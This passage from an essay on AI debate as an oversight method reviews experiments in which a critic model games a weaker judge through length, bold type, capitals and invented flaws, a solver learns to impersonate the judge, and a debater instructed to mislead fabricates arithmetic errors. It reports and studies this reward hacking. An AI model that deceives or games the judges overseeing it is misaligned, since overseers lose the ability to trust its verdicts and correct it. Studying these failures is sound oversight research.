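Two other ways of helping the judge made things worse. Alice learned to fool the judge even faster when it compared two solutions side by side, and requiring her to write numbered steps lowered her accuracy. This suggests that the benefit came from having an opponent, not just from giving the judge more to look at.

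In the halving game used in the proofs, the debaters narrow their dispute to one small step, and the judge's verdict on that step decides the debate. In this experiment, however, Bob might prove that a step is wrong when Alice's final answer is still right, so the judge might have to solve the whole problem to decide who wins. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this loses some of debate's theoretical advantage. Their experiment supports the general idea that a critic makes a judge harder to fool, but it does not test whether narrowing a dispute lets a judge decide questions far beyond its own ability.

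### A critic who wins by writing more

Debate worked in these runs only after the researchers restricted the critic. In preliminary runs, Bob's criticisms grew longer, and he won almost every debate because the judge favored long answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The team capped Bob's criticisms at 50, 100 or 150 words, though he could still reason privately at any length. Even with this cap, he used bold type and capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. Kenton and colleagues think that, by default, debate training probably produces a debater who hacks the judge.

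The theorems imply that the debater with the right answer can win regardless of who speaks last. Bob always spoke last here, and without the limit he won even when Alice was right. Several assumptions could be to blame, as Duhem's problem would lead us to expect. The researchers blamed the judge's preference for length, and noted that Bob can adapt his criticism to Alice's solution while she has to prepare for anything he might say. Either way, the judge was not accurate enough for the theorems to apply.

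A word limit is the repair used earlier as a made-up example of Lakatos's ad hoc₁. It could add empirical content if paired with a claim about judges. Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong enough judges might allow longer exchanges without being fooled, so the best limit would rise with the judge's ability. Nobody has reported testing this. The limit also has a drawback, because explaining a subtle mistake in a proof may take more than 150 words.

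Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the solver in that experiment became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The solver could already handle most of the problems before training, so debate had less room to improve it. But the result fits the view of Brown-Cohen and Kenton, who say that Bob may lie as long as Alice's first answer improves, because they use only that answer when they deploy the model. This goal is weaker than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that both debaters would try to tell the truth.

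### Had the debaters stopped improving?

Buhl and colleagues proposed checking for good play by keeping one debater fixed while the other continues to train. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar test, saving copies of the debaters throughout training and matching them against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither consistently beat the other's older copies, and they did not seem to be cycling through strategies, as debaters in a game without an equilibrium might.

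This is encouraging, but debaters can stop improving long before they play optimally. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to train Bob to tell whether a solution was right. He learned to do it well, so he had abilities that debate had not brought out. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, whether or not that meant attacking Alice, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for him to learn from.

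Kenton and colleagues also told the debaters to misbehave. When instructed to give wrong answers, Alice did so at first and sometimes revealed the instruction, but training made her about as accurate at her peak as an Alice with normal instructions. Bob was harder to correct. With a weaker judge, a Bob who had been told to mislead was vague at first and often missed Alice's obvious errors. Later in training he invented arithmetic mistakes, and the judge believed him. The researchers say that instructions are a mild test, because a model that has learned bad aims during training may not give them up as easily.

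None of these experiments tested collusion. Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that even in theory, debate gives accurate verdicts only if both sides try as hard as they can to win. They expect to start with models that do not yet collude and to train them in a way that keeps them from starting to.

### Does the critic have to improve too?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found a cheaper way to study the effects of training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues had a model write 50 solutions to each question and 50 criticisms of each solution, and a weaker model judged every pair. To imitate a better-trained solver, they gave more weight to the solutions that won most often, as if the solver had written several and submitted the best. They imitated a better-trained critic the same way, by giving more weight to its most damaging criticisms.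 With 20 replies to every criticism, each question took more than 50,000 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

This resembles the two-turn debate in the 2018 paper, where Alice needs a statement that survives every reply Bob could make. But here Alice and Bob have 50 options each instead of every possible one, and the judge makes mistakes.

The researchers used 28 questions about programming, formal mathematical proofs and visual puzzles. When they selected solutions by the judge's opinion alone, the selected solutions to the programming questions won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this problem, but making the critic better at winning had almost no effect on whether the selected solutions were right.

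This seems to count against the theory, in which Bob has to find the best reply, but the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. Selecting the strongest few criticisms out of 50 leaves little data, so the estimates become noisier as the critic gets better. Some questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference. To save money, the researchers also turned off the debaters' private reasoning. As a result, the critic often listed several nonexistent flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had stopped trusting it.

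In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, by contrast, training against a critic that never changed worked no better than having no critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob has to learn alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible. Long training can teach Alice a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may fall for it each time. Selecting among 50 solutions to one question can't teach her such a trick. The researchers at Arcadia Alignment say their method cannot detect tricks of this kind.

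### Weak judges and longer debates

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judging without any training. One model solves a problem, a second copy of it agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model from the same family decides whether the solution is right. Debate made judges more accurate than consultancy did in five of the eight combinations of models and subjects tested, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. In the other three, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

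The judges that gained nothing tended to summarize the critic's points without checking them, or made basic arithmetic mistakes when they did check. Even the judges that gained may have done so mainly by trusting a better-informed critic. In one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for everyone, which explains some of the difference. Still, this judge fell far short of the one in the proofs, which checks the final claim and can't be persuaded to ignore the result.

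One of the five gains also depends on what debate is compared with. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. A judge who accepts everything therefore scores badly even if most solutions are right. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models on math, judges scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy. But judges who saw only the solution, with no speeches, scored 0.750. Debate beat consultancy here because consultancy lowered the judges' score, while debate left it almost unchanged.

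A commenter objected that this was a more elaborate way of grading rather than adversarial debate, because the critic was free to agree with the solver. Elasky and colleagues accepted the description and said they also wanted to test zero-sum debates. The experiment can therefore show when a judge benefits from a good critic, but not what a critic will do when it is rewarded for winning.

All three groups tested whether a judge does better if the debate continues after the first criticism.

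| Setting | Effect of adding rebuttals |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's math training, normal judge | No benefit |
| Google DeepMind's math training, weakened judge | More reliable verdicts and more accurate solutions |
| Best-of-N selection, programming and visual puzzles | More accurate solutions |
| Best-of-N selection, formal proofs | Less accurate solutions |
| Judging without training, on logic, math and code | No benefit |

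In the 2018 theorem, every additional turn lets the judge settle a larger class of problems, but a third statement may not help with a problem that two can settle. Google DeepMind's result suggests that a reply helps when the judge still makes mistakes after hearing the critic. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than fifty words. Bob then won by bluffing, for example by quoting things Alice had never written. When Alice could reply, training with the weakened judge produced solutions nearly as accurate as those from training with the normal judge and no reply.

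But the weakest judges in the study by Elasky and colleagues gained nothing from replies, so a judge's weakness alone does not explain the pattern. A judge who doesn't check the critic's claims may not check the solver's either. In formal proofs, giving the solver more time to think helped more than debate did.

### Cross-examination without a test

Nobody appears to have published a test of cross-examination with language models in the form that the NEXP proof requires, though this is based on a limited search of preprints. This is surprising, because cross-examination is easy to set up with language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that a researcher can run several copies of the same model, or delete the earlier messages of the debate before asking one model a question.

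People are harder to copy, so Barnes and colleagues described several games that approximate cross-examination, including one between two teams of two. A debater could ask a copy the same question about ten times and show the judge the most useful answer. They wrote that the rule seemed to help in practice, but this was an impression rather than a measured result.

Some experiments with language models have let debaters be questioned, but have not used isolated copies of the debaters to answer. In one version of the debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the judge could question either debater. Everyone could see the question for the rest of the debate, and the model that answered had seen everything up to that point, so it could adjust its answer to suit the argument under attack. Cross-examination is meant to prevent this. More recently, Holland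 and colleagues studied a protocol with cross-examination, but through proofs rather than experiments.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an implementation, though it involves no arguing debaters and no language model. In it, a judge questions a single prover and can return it to an earlier state before asking another question. The prover then has no record of the earlier questions, so it can't tailor its answers to them. This gives the judge the same protection as questioning isolated copies of the prover.

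One experiment tested the method with a digit classifier like the one from 2018, which sees six pixels at a time. The prover claimed that the classifier would name a particular digit for most of a large set of random six-pixel views of an image. The set ranged in size from 256 views to about 67 million, but the median number of times the judge consulted the classifier stayed between 74 and 80.

We can calculate that figure beforehand. The method applies only to results that stay the same when a fraction ε of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the prover's claim is false, more than that fraction of its recorded answers must be false, so t random checks all miss the errors with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵗ. The researchers wanted this probability to be at most 2⁻⁴¹, about one in two trillion. In their images, the median ε was between 0.30 and 0.32. The formula gives 80 checks for 0.30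 and 74 for 0.32.

The experiment shows that the method runs and how long it takes. At the largest size, the judge needed about an eighth of the time it would have taken to do the whole computation, while the prover needed about 60 times as long. The experiment does not show that the method would catch a language model lying. Guan and colleagues point out that for a simple majority vote, the judge could have estimated the answer from about as many random views without a prover.

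### Did a theorem predict any of these results?

Obfuscated arguments are the best example of a problem predicted from theory before it appeared in an experiment. Irving and others had raised it years before it occurred in the human debates. The prediction came from asking what happens when one of the theorem's assumptions is false, a question people would have been less likely to ask if nobody had written the assumption down. But the theory gave no indication of how common the problem would be.

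Another possible example is the threshold of judging ability that Irving and colleagues inferred from the PSPACE theorem. Elasky and colleagues later found, similarly, that judges below a certain level gained nothing. But the theorem gives no figure for the threshold, and even without complexity theory, one would expect a judge who makes mistakes in arithmetic to get little out of an argument about math. Google DeepMind's judge helped Alice but still seems to have held Bob back. Someone defending the threshold claim can say that this judge was below the threshold too, and nobody can show otherwise without a figure.

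Before running their experiment with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues predicted that a judge that could not solve the problems alone would rely more on the debate, and so benefit more from an extra turn. They were right. However, the prediction follows from common sense about judges and would have been just as reasonable without any proofs about PSPACE.

Irving and colleagues gave a mathematical argument that moving second is an advantage in the digit game. Any winning strategy for the first player also works for the second, who can ignore the opponent's latest move. The honest player did win more often when moving second in all four versions of the game. With six pixels and a liar who did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest player won 81.5% of games when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. But the argument is about revealing pixels, and because it appeared in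 the same paper as the results, we can't tell whether it came before them.

The later protocols make less obvious predictions, and none of these experiments tested them. No experiment sorted arguments into robust and fragile ones before the debates and compared how they went, or measured whether the amount a judge has to read grows with the logarithm of the size of the task. Guan and Hou updated the estimator five times as often as the prover, as the theory recommends, but they tried no other ratio, so their experiment cannot show whether the recommendation is good.

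The theory has influenced the experiments in other ways. Jonah Brown-Cohen, who helped prove most of the theorems since 2023, also worked on Google DeepMind's training runs, which used a version of the training game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. But the reported results, such as Alice's impersonations and Bob's capital letters, came from watching the models, and the rule that made debate work was a word limit that appears in none of the proofs.
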